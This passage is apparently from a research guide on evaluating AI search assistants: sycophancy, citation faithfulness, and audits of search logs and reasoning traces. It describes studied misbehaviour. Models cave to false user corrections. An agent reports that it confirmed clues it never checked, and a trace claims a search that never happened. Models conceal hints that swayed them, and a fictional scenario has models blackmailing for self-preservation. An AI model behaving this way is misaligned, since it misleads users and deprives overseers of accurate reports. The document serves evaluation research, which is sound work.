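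In Chinese, by contrast, only the answers that agreed first and then pushed back indirectly had a significant effect. This may be chance, because each combination of the three languages and four kinds of answer had only about 25 readers if the groups were equal. The readers were also paid workers, not students who needed the information. Still, the experiment gives evaluators good reason to record where the correction appears and whether it is explicit. A user who wants a reading list may miss a correction in line 30 that a grader looking for one would find.

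### Why the test needs true claims

Every audit described so far in this section rewards contradiction, because its claims are false or misleading. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 100 false and 100 true claims:

| | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 75% |
| Model B | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 87.5% |

An audit that contained only false claims would rank model A above model B, because A rejects 90 of the 100 false claims and B rejects 80. But A also rejects 40 of the 100 true claims, while B rejects only 5. Overall, A judges 150 of the 200 claims correctly and B judges 175.

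The better model depends partly on what users ask about. If *f* is the share of their claims that are false, the two accuracies are:

*A: 0.90f + 0.60(1 − f)*

*B: 0.80f + 0.95(1 − f)*

Model A is more accurate only if *f* is above 0.35 ÷ 0.45, or about 78%. Few users ask about more false claims than true ones. If 100 of every 1,000 claims are false, A rejects 90 false claims and 360 true ones, so only 20% of its rejections are correct. B rejects 80 false claims and 45 true ones, so 64% of its rejections are correct.

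Some mistakes also do more harm than others. On the balanced set, A misses 10 fewer false claims than B but rejects 35 more true ones, so A is better if missing a false claim does more than 3.5 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That might hold for a rumour about a dangerous medicine, but the evaluator should state this judgement openly instead of building it into the choice of claims.

Attempts to make models more critical can also lead them to challenge true statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports that starting models' answers with "Wait a minute" increased pushback against false statements, but some of the increase came with more wrong challenges to true ones. The second effect was detectable only because a quarter of the paper's statements were true.

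### False corrections from the user

A user may also "correct" an answer that was right. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested this case on mostly small models without search. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly when asked in two different wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the answer, confidently asserted a false one, repeated it and finally appealed to authority.

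Under this pressure, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 adopted the false answer on 89.7% of the questions, and the 9-billion-parameter version did so on 55.4%. The two question sets differed because each version got only questions it could answer, but the larger version also did better on the questions they shared. The rates depend heavily on how hard the user pushes. For the 4-billion-parameter version, spreading the same cues over several turns instead of giving them all at once near the end raised adoption by 27.3 percentage points.

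Two models that adopted false claims at similar rates differed in how often they returned to the right answer. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false claim on 95.8% of its questions, and a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters did so on 92.5%. When Dutta and colleagues asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model returned to the right answer every time. Llama did so in only 8% of cases, though this rose to 28.6% in a later run with more carefully checked questions. In a separate comparison of 46 such failures, replacing the conversation with a neutral one raised Llama's correct answers from 16 to 42, so the record of the argument had been stopping it from giving facts it could still produce.

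To test a model with search, the evaluator can let it find good evidence and answer correctly before the user wrongly objects. The test should also include cases where the model's first answer is wrong and the user corrects it, because a model that never changes its answer would pass a test made up only of false corrections. In both cases, a sound model rechecks the evidence and gives the answer that the evidence supports. The evaluator can repeat the question a few turns later to see whether the model still gives that answer.

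### From a correct answer to a later decision

People often ask models for summaries or recommendations rather than individual facts. A model that rejects a false claim when asked about it directly may still rely on the claim in these tasks. In October 2026, Tian and Rizoiu investigated this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* by training models on false statements. Because they altered training rather than search, their results suggest what to test in a model with web search but don't predict the outcome.

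The main experiment trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about which of several cities might be a country's capital, and a program used the answers to choose one of eight cities. The program was fixed, so only the model's answers could change the choice.

Tian and Rizoiu next tried to repair the damage. They took models trained on false statements in place of the true ones and trained them again on the true statements. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, so they would have passed an ordinary factual test. Yet the program chose the right city only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from chance. With models that had received the same extra training but had never been trained on the false statements, the figure was 88.4%. The damage was much smaller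 when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones. After correction, those models led the program to the right city 82.7% of the time.

They also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. When asked for general accounts of the fires, models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. An evaluator who searched the answers for that number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

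An evaluator can adapt this case to search by giving a model both a false post and the police statement. In one copy of the conversation, the evaluator asks directly how many people police charged over deliberately lit fires. In another, the evaluator asks for a briefing on the causes of the fires, or whether the number charged was above 50, without mentioning the post. A control run leaves out the false post, because the model may make mistakes in the briefing even without it. If the model answers the direct question correctly but mentions mass arson arrests in the briefing more often than in the control run, it has not applied the correction beyond the direct question.

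<!-- For the editor: this section leaves out the NPR and NewsGuard test. The researcher's note says the tool refused the NPR original as "not to be used", also under other addresses, and leaves it to you whether that covers the Michigan Public copy. If you clear the copy, the test belongs after "NewsGuard's audits". -->

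## Checking whether cited sources were used

By opening a link cited beside a claim, a reader can investigate whether the site is a good source for the subject and whether the page supports the claim. Testing whether the page influenced the answer takes an experiment.

A citation can pass one check and fail another. If a model accurately copies a drug dose from an anonymous blog, the page supports the claim and influenced the answer, but it is a poor source. A post-rationalised citation can point to a good source that supports the claim, even though the source did not influence the answer.

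### Rating the cited sites

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (February 2026) graded the cited pages but not the answers. They put 100 questions to eight language models with search, Google Search and three search tools built for AI, and collected 3,996 sources. The questions came in equal numbers from sets on shopping, multi-step reasoning, fact-checking, debate and everyday topics.

A model judge scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, transparent ownership, an accountable author, the site's authority and a clear layout. The overall score is out of 100, and each content criterion counts 1.5 times as much as each of the others.

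GPT-5 came first with 89.1, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4. The other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8. GPT-5's pages did well on accuracy, neutrality and authority but averaged only 3.9 points for relevance, compared with 4.3 for Grok's. A system can therefore get a high total even if some of its reputable pages only partly answer the question.

The order of the lower ten is uncertain. On 45 pages that two graduate students had also graded, the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.4 to 0.9 points on individual criteria and by 0.2 points on the average of all eight. The gap between third and twelfth place is about 0.18 points on the same scale. Random errors mostly cancel out over about 330 pages per system, but a bias towards one kind of page would not. The researchers also used the 45 pages to choose examples for the judge's instructions, so its errors on new pages may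 be larger. One of the researchers is affiliated with Gensee, whose search tool came third.

### Rating suitability and support together

Whether a source is suitable also depends on the subject. A programmers' forum may be the best place to learn about a software bug and a bad place to learn about a medicine. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, took this into account. They sent 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten models from five providers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini classify 761,495 citations, which they scored on three criteria:

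| Criterion | Example of a failure | Citations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The page's purpose fits the question | A sales page cited for a factual question | 5.1% |
| The kind of source suits the subject | A personal blog cited for a medical question | 27.1% |
| The page supports the citing text | A claim that appears nowhere on the page | 30.6% |

The suitability score comes from a grid of ten subjects and six kinds of publisher. A wiki or forum gets the highest score for programming and the lowest for medicine. The grid doesn't account for the quality of the individual page, so an excellent medical blog fails and a careless government page passes.

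The support score has five levels, and only the bottom two, no support and loosely related evidence, count as failures. An answer that reverses a page's claim, or turns a hedged claim into a firm one, gets the middle level and passes, so the 30.6% leaves out some serious distortions.

Whether a citation passed one check was a poor predictor of whether it passed another. The share of citations that failed all three checks was 0.42%, as expected if failures were independent. Some models had opposite strengths. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations lacked support. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%.

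Part of this contrast may come from how Seo and colleagues extracted the text to grade. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took two sentences around each citation marker, which may include a claim the model never attributed to that page. For Anthropic and Google, they used text that the provider returns with the link. They call this field "cited_text", and in Anthropic's search tool the field with that name holds an extract from the page, not from the answer. If they graded that extract, Claude's citations would pass whenever the downloaded page still contained it. An evaluator comparing providers should take the citing sentence from the answer for every provider.

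Seo and colleagues also couldn't retrieve the pages behind 36.8% of citations. Most of the failures were on forums, blogs and social media, so they expect the true share of unsuitable sources to be higher.

Even a low rate of unsupported citations affects many answers when each answer has several citations. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations lacked support, but because it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, 62.9% of its answers contained at least one unsupported citation.

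These differences may not be visible in the answer. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations passed the support check. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed the check.

### Tracing the 11% figure for Google's AI Overviews

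AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. Popular Science reported that a May 2026 study found 11% of "results" unsupported by their citations. The study is *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, in which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 Overviews. They used a language model to split the Overviews into individual claims and check each one.

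The 11% is a share of claims, not of Overviews. Of 98,020 claims, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% had cited pages both for and against them. Of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues could check, 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim. Popular Science also quotes their remark that a reader of the summary alone has "no way to detect" the failure and applies it to the full 11%, but the researchers were writing only about the 2.7% that contradicted a source.

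The 11% may be too high, because the researchers didn't download pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers read them, which made correct forecasts look unsupported. On the other hand, the researchers counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the Overview supported it, even if the page linked beside the claim didn't.

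A later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found far less support in Overviews collected for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. After correcting for their classifier's errors, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims without any citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, but that advice appeared in none of the cited pages.

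Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims. Google's system may have changed between the two audits, but the methods also differed. Xu and colleagues examined only 74 health Overviews, all from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used detailed questions from a medical benchmark. They also used a different classifier and could score only about half of the statements. A support rate therefore depends on the questions and the checking method as well as the product, and anyone quoting one should name all three.

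Neither audit gives a reason to substitute one check for another. Xu and colleagues found that source credibility and support for the claims were largely unrelated. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between support and accuracy as measured by doctors' grading criteria.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between citation support and citation faithfulness in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a supported citation "correct". To be faithful, it must also cite a document that the model retrieved. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with the help of retrieved documents.

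In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another states that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that takes the answer from the first document and one that answers from memory may produce the same sentence and link, so reading the answer and the document cannot reveal post-rationalisation. A model that searches only for the word "Berlin" might instead cite the night-life document, and a support check would catch that error.

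An evaluator therefore has to change the documents and check how the answer and its citations respond. Wallat and colleagues give two conditions for a faithful citation. If adding irrelevant material leaves the answer unchanged, the citation should stay the same too. If the relevant fact in the cited document is changed, the model should change its statement or rely on other evidence or its memory. Researchers have since designed a controlled experiment for each condition.

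### Planting words in another passage

The planting probe tests whether irrelevant words can change which passage a model cites. The evaluator takes a few words from the model's answer, adds them to a passage the model didn't cite for the claim being tested, and asks the question again. The passage that supports the claim stays where it was.

In one example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Another passage summarised a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of the television passage, the model gave the same answer but cited that passage instead.

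Wallat and colleagues had introduced the probe with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to cite documents. When they planted the words in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The figure rose to 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and to 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

These figures don't include a control run without the planted words. A model might cite the altered passage for some other reason, and the planted words would get the credit. Khan and Bhuyan therefore calculate:

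*effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them*

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the second share is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original prompt and the researchers set the model to give the same output for the same prompt. With such passages, Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%) on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that Wikipedia can answer, and for 2.9% of claims on a set built from web text.

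The control matters most for a passage that the answer already cites for another claim. On Natural Questions, the researchers selected 69 such passages, all of which were cited somewhere in the answer without the planted words. With the planted words, 58 of them (84%) were still cited, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation if reported without the control. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting changed the result for 9 of the 69 (13%).

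The control doesn't explain Command R+'s 57% rate, because the comparable control for Qwen is zero. The two experiments used different models, citation formats and rules for choosing the words. Wallat and colleagues also counted only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

Khan and Bhuyan next asked whether training a model to find correct answers also makes its citations more faithful. They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards based mainly on the final answer. The table shows how often planting moved a citation to a previously uncited passage.

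| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved significantly on the original, and the only significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on web text. The experiment could reliably detect a change of about 7 points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The result is unsurprising, since an agent that gives the right answer with the wrong citation still earns its reward for the answer.

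Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation could also be a clumsy way of following instructions. They had told the model to use only the supplied passages, and after planting, the television passage did contain words from the claim. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

The probe also can't show where the answer came from. A moved citation isn't evidence that the model answered from memory, because the model may have read Ledger's name in the right passage and then attached the wrong number. An unmoved citation doesn't prove that the model used the page either, since it could have remembered the answer and chosen the same matching passage both times. The 14.0% therefore measures how often a crude change in wording redirects a citation, not the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

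### Changing a fact in every passage

Counterfactual value substitution tests more directly whether an answer came from the passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used these steps:

1. Ask a question and find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value throughout the passages, including their titles.
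3. Ask the question again.
4. Count the claim as drawn from the passages if the model gives the false value, and from memory if it repeats the original one.

For example, when the year of the first iPhone was changed to 1967 in every passage, Qwen2.5-7B replied that Apple had released it on 29 June 1967. That answer is wrong, but it came from the passages. When a date for the Seljuk Empire was replaced with 1866, the same model still wrote that the empire had begun in 1037, and it cited two of the passages.

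The main test used 800 questions per model and five passages per question. The percentages in the middle column exclude cases where the model gave neither value or the researchers could not otherwise decide.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% |
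| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% |

The four larger models attached links to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so a reader could tell almost nothing from a link about where the claim had come from. Among the Qwen models, the share of claims from memory tended to rise with size, perhaps because larger models remember more. But Llama 3.1 8B had almost twice the share of the similarly sized Qwen model, so size is only part of the explanation.

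This test can easily go wrong. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could take "2016 Summer Olympics" from a title, ignore the false year below it, and be counted as answering from memory. After they corrected the titles and discarded questions that contained the value, the share of answers counted as coming from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

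#### Why support checkers did not find these claims

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify the claims from memory with software that judges whether a text supports a claim. If the main checker were given one claim from memory and one from the passages, and picked the less supported one as the claim from memory, it would be right 45% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and none of the results differed reliably from chance. Three other checkers did no better overall.

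Abbas and colleagues argue that support checking can't avoid this failure, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. They are right about ordinary use. If the model's memory and the cited page both give 1037, even a perfect support checker can't show which one the model used.

But the experiment doesn't demonstrate this, because the checkers read the altered passages. The altered page had 1866 where the answer gave 1037, so a careful checker should have detected the contradiction. The chance-level results therefore also show that these small checkers often missed a changed number. A stronger checker might do well on altered passages and still be unable to detect post-rationalisation on unaltered ones.

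Another method compares how confident the model is in a claim's value with and without the passages. Given two claims, only one of which came from memory, the best versions picked out the one from memory about 79% of the time, on average. But claims from memory were so rare that fewer than half of the flagged claims were from memory.

The method also measures whether a model can answer without sources more than whether it uses the sources it is given. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 claims, but when it was given altered passages, its answers matched them for 191 of those claims. A correct closed-book answer is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use its sources when it had them.

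#### When the false value is implausible

The results depend heavily on how far the new year is from the true one:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that normally relies on a passage may reasonably reject it when it has been altered to give an absurd date. The test then counts the answer as coming from memory, even though the model might have used the unaltered passage. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the measure as resistance to contradicting evidence, and consider the result from the smallest change the best approximation of where an ordinary answer comes from. The rate also depends on the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 5.4% with no worked examples to 12.6% with four.

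In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the false value and the one from its memory, and added that the source seemed wrong. This happened five times with Llama, once with Qwen2.5-7B and never with the smaller models. For example, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the 14B model gave that year but added that the dates looked too high and might be an error.

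A user would probably want this warning, but it doesn't fit either of the test's two categories. Because these answers gave the false value, the researchers counted them as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate of claims from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Reporting them separately is better, because the model had evidently used both the passages and its memory.

### What remains unknown about commercial search assistants

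These experiments show that models can cite passages they didn't need, but we can't assume the same rates for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, because the models in the two controlled experiments had at most 14 billion parameters. A larger model may know more answers in advance, but it may also follow evidence more carefully or notice a false value more often. The trend among the Qwen models doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

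The models also received a fixed set of short passages, whereas a commercial assistant chooses its own queries and pages. A model that remembers an answer can search for that answer by name, find a page that confirms it and cite the page. Its memory has then influenced which evidence it reads, and a test with fixed passages can't detect this. Khan and Bhuyan had to switch off search even for the three agents trained to use it. One of them, Search-R1, declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

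Wallat and colleagues point out that some systems write the answer first and then look for documents to support it. Citations added this way can't be faithful, however well the pages support the claims, because the system didn't use those pages to write the answer. An outsider may not know whether a commercial product works this way.

An evaluator can run this test by editing pages saved from a real search, since they can't alter the live web. In the marriage example, the evaluator could take the pages from a search on 1 June 2026 and change the total of 38 to 41 wherever it appears, including in titles and snippets. Zhang's "37 that followed" the Netherlands would have to become 40, and any list of countries would need three more names. Otherwise the model could work out the original total from the rest of the page.

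Changing every page tests whether the evidence as a whole influenced the answer. To test whether the cited page did, the evaluator also has to change only that page, and to repeat the question with nothing changed because the answer may vary by chance.

| What the model does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Gives the new value when only the cited page changes | The cited page influenced the answer |
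| Gives the new value only when every page changes | The pages influenced the answer, but the cited page was not decisive |
| Keeps the old value even when every page changes | The model relied on memory or rejected the new value as implausible |
| Gives the new value but objects to it | The model used both the pages and its memory |

The second row doesn't prove that the citation was unfaithful. Changing the cited page makes it conflict with the other pages, and a model that had used it before the change might then sensibly side with the majority.

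## Reading the stated reasoning and the search log

An auditor who has only the record of a finished search can't edit the pages and run the search again, but can still use the search log and the reasoning trace to find unsupported steps and possible explanations to test. The log doesn't show how much weight the model gave each page, and the trace may omit whatever decided the answer.

### Finding unsupported steps in a log

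Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had experts mark the errors in 2,790 logs. The logs came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which each worked through 465 research questions in each of two agent systems. The researchers split every log into spans, which are stretches of work with a single aim, such as checking a source or comparing candidates. A span counted as an error if the agent made, relied on or repeated a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected its path to the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses did not count.

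At least one error appeared in 97.3% of the runs that ended with a wrong answer and in 36.9% of those that ended with the right one.

In one of these successful runs, the agent had to find the title of a doctoral student's 2008 essay about a nineteenth-century war. One clue was that the author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The agent passed the search to a second agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri had given all seven. The log showed no searches by the second agent, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent still treated the count as verified and repeated in its final report that it had independently confirmed every clue. Its answer, the title of an essay on the Crimean War, was correct.

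The second agent may have run searches that the system failed to log. The experts' objection holds either way, since nobody could confirm the seven talks from the log. An evaluator should check that the log covers every agent before concluding that one of them invented a result.

Wang and colleagues also built a program that lists the claims an agent relies on and labels the support for each as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Human auditors can use the same labels. In the marriage example, Zhang's count directly supports the answer 38, while Pew's "nearly 40 places" supports it only weakly. After 18 June, a report of the Nepal ruling conflicts with that answer. If the model gave a total that appeared on none of its pages, the support would be missing.

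The errors were concentrated late in the runs. The experts marked 2.9% of retrieval spans as errors, compared with 60.5% of spans where the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those where it wrote its final answer. The definition of an error explains at least part of the apparent conflict with the BBC news questions, where chatbots failed mostly because they had not found the right evidence. The experts didn't count a fruitless search as an error, but they did count settling on an answer after one, so the low rate for retrieval doesn't mean that the agents searched well.

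Models are poor at this kind of auditing. On 1,000 of the logs, four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the first error only 10.3% to 15.7% of the time with a plain prompt. The claim-checking program raised this to between 19.9% and 24.1%. In a question about a snooker match, most of the automated auditors noticed that an agent had applied a clue about the loser to the winner, but missed the earlier mistake that led to it. The agent had settled on that match before checking the other clues. In the essay case, many found no error, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the correct answer swayed them. An evaluator could test this by removing the final answer from the log before the model judge reads it.

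### Following the evidence to the answer

A log lists events in order, which makes it hard to see which searches contributed to the answer. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns each log into a graph. Each query is a point, and a line connects it to a later query or to the answer if the agent visibly used its results there. A separate point represents prior knowledge, and lines connect it to any query or answer containing names, dates or other details that came from neither the question nor a retrieved page.

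They then score the graph on whether the path from evidence to answer suits the question, whether the queries behind the answer covered the question's requirements, and how much of the support came from prior knowledge. They applied this method to 1,350 runs by five agents, most built on open models with about 30 billion parameters.

The combined score correctly predicted whether the answer was right in 77.6% of runs. A GPT-5.2 judge that read the whole log was correct in 73.8%, and calling every answer wrong would have been correct in about 58%. It mattered where in the search an agent dealt with a requirement. On one set of questions, when Sang and colleagues counted the requirements that any query mentioned, a successful run outscored a failed one only 46% of the time, no better than chance. When they counted only requirements on the main path to the answer, the figure rose to 76%. Searching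 a log for signs that the model "considered" something is therefore a weak test.

They also audited 100 runs in which the score and the outcome did not match. In 68, the agent had a high score but a wrong answer. In one of these, the agent linked the clues to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without evidence, then kept collecting facts about them even after finding some that contradicted the question. It scored well because it had worked through the clues in an orderly way.

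In the other 32 runs, the agent had a low score but a right answer. One agent reached its answers by repeating nearly identical queries, which is wasteful but not unsound. In a smaller group of runs, the agent relied on remembered facts that no page had confirmed, which is a better reason to doubt the method. An auditor therefore has to find out why a score is low before treating it as evidence of poor source weighting. The 68–32 split is also not a general rate. The two least accurate agents supplied 50 of the 68 high-scoring failures, partly because they gave the most wrong answers.

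The graphs contain errors. The program matched human-drawn graphs well overall, with an average F1 score of 0.86, but scored only 0.76 for the lines from prior knowledge. Sang and colleagues also acknowledge that the graphs miss any influence that doesn't appear in the log, so a graph can't rule out that the model already remembered the answer.

### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

A model can explain in its reasoning trace why it believed one page over another, which might seem to fill this gap. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested whether the explanation changes when the decision does. The experiment used 200 factual questions, half about well-known subjects and half about obscure ones, and eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Versions with and without a thinking mode counted as separate models.

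Each model saw a document with a false answer. For the obscure subjects, the comparison used two prompts. In one, a user presented the document as a source that contradicted the model's earlier answer. The other was an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

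A program then rated how similar the two pieces of reasoning were. The average score was 0.784 for these opposite decisions, 0.817 when the model had made the same decision twice, and 0.140 for unrelated questions. The average for opposite decisions was thus 96% of the average for matching ones.

For example, a document falsely described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim once and rejected it once. Both times it wrote that Seki was a Japanese amateur astronomer who had discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and who taught or played the guitar. The similarity was 0.916.

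But the two texts differ in how they treat the claim. When Claude accepted it, it suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. When it rejected the claim, it wrote that the description did not fit what it knew. One decisive sentence among several lines of biography has little effect on a measure of overall similarity. Jeripity Venkata had also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before the comparison, and these may be the words that show which source the model trusted.

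The sample is also small, with each model contributing between 3 and 13 of the 71 pairs. Only GPT-4o's reasoning differed reliably between opposite answers. The experiment is good evidence that much of a trace is background the model would write whatever it decided, but weaker evidence that the stated reasons are unrelated to the decision.

Models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure subjects, they tended to give higher ratings when they had known the fact beforehand, but prior knowledge accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. A high rating is therefore little reassurance, though a low one is still a reason to look more closely at the answer.

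Some traces described checks that the model could not have made. In an experiment without search, Llama 4 Maverick was given a document that placed The Hague in Douglas County, and it wrote that it had "found" a village of that name in Nebraska. No such village exists. When a model does have a search tool, an auditor can catch invented checks by comparing every check described in the trace with the search log.

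### Influences missing from the answer

A user often sees only the final answer or a summary of the trace, and these can omit influences that the full trace mentions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young searched the thinking and the final answer separately for words that referred to the hint.

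| Model | Hint mentioned in the thinking | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.5% | 28.6% |

Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that the models were prompted to select one answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint. Either way, someone who read only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would never have learned that the hints existed.

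A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning depended on the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method, which counted certain keywords as enough, gave 82.6% for the same cases. The two methods differed most on the professor's opinion, where they gave 53.9% and 97.3% respectively. This hint is the closest to a web source, so the same problem is likely when coding a search model's trace, since a model can discuss a page at length without stating that the page settled the question.

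An unmentioned influence may not be visible at any single point in the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took traces in which a small DeepSeek model had followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They copied the first sentence of a trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times and counted how often it reached the hinted answer. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

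An evaluator with an open-weight model can adapt this method to source weighting. The model first answers a question using a page that carries a famous publisher's name. The evaluator then copies parts of the model's reasoning trace into a prompt where the same page has no name. If the model gives the original answer more often as more of the trace is copied, the name may have affected the reasoning without being mentioned in it. Repeating the test with a trace written without the name would show how much any trace pulls the model towards its conclusion.

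A model's stated reason can also have little effect on its decision. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models resorted to blackmail and wrote about preserving themselves. Models often return to an idea after one sentence is removed, so the researchers regenerated the reasoning until self-preservation no longer appeared anywhere in it. This barely changed the decision to blackmail, while removing sentences that formed a plan changed it more.

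The way an evaluator edits the trace also affects the result. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on average, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore poor evidence that the idea it expresses is unimportant.

### Testing an explanation by changing its supposed cause

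A stronger test of an explanation is to ask what would change the answer, make that change and compare. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated a version of this:

1. Find a surprising response and propose a feature of the prompt that might have caused it.
2. Ask the model, or an outside observer, whether editing that feature would change the response.
3. Make the edit and collect 30 responses to each version of the prompt.
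4. Compare the prediction with the change in how often the response occurs.

They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. They left out the cases in between.

Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, with a note in its trace that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so its position had mattered far more than its fame. Likewise, a search model may have chosen a page for its rank even if its stated reason is the page's reputation, and an evaluator can test this by reordering the results.

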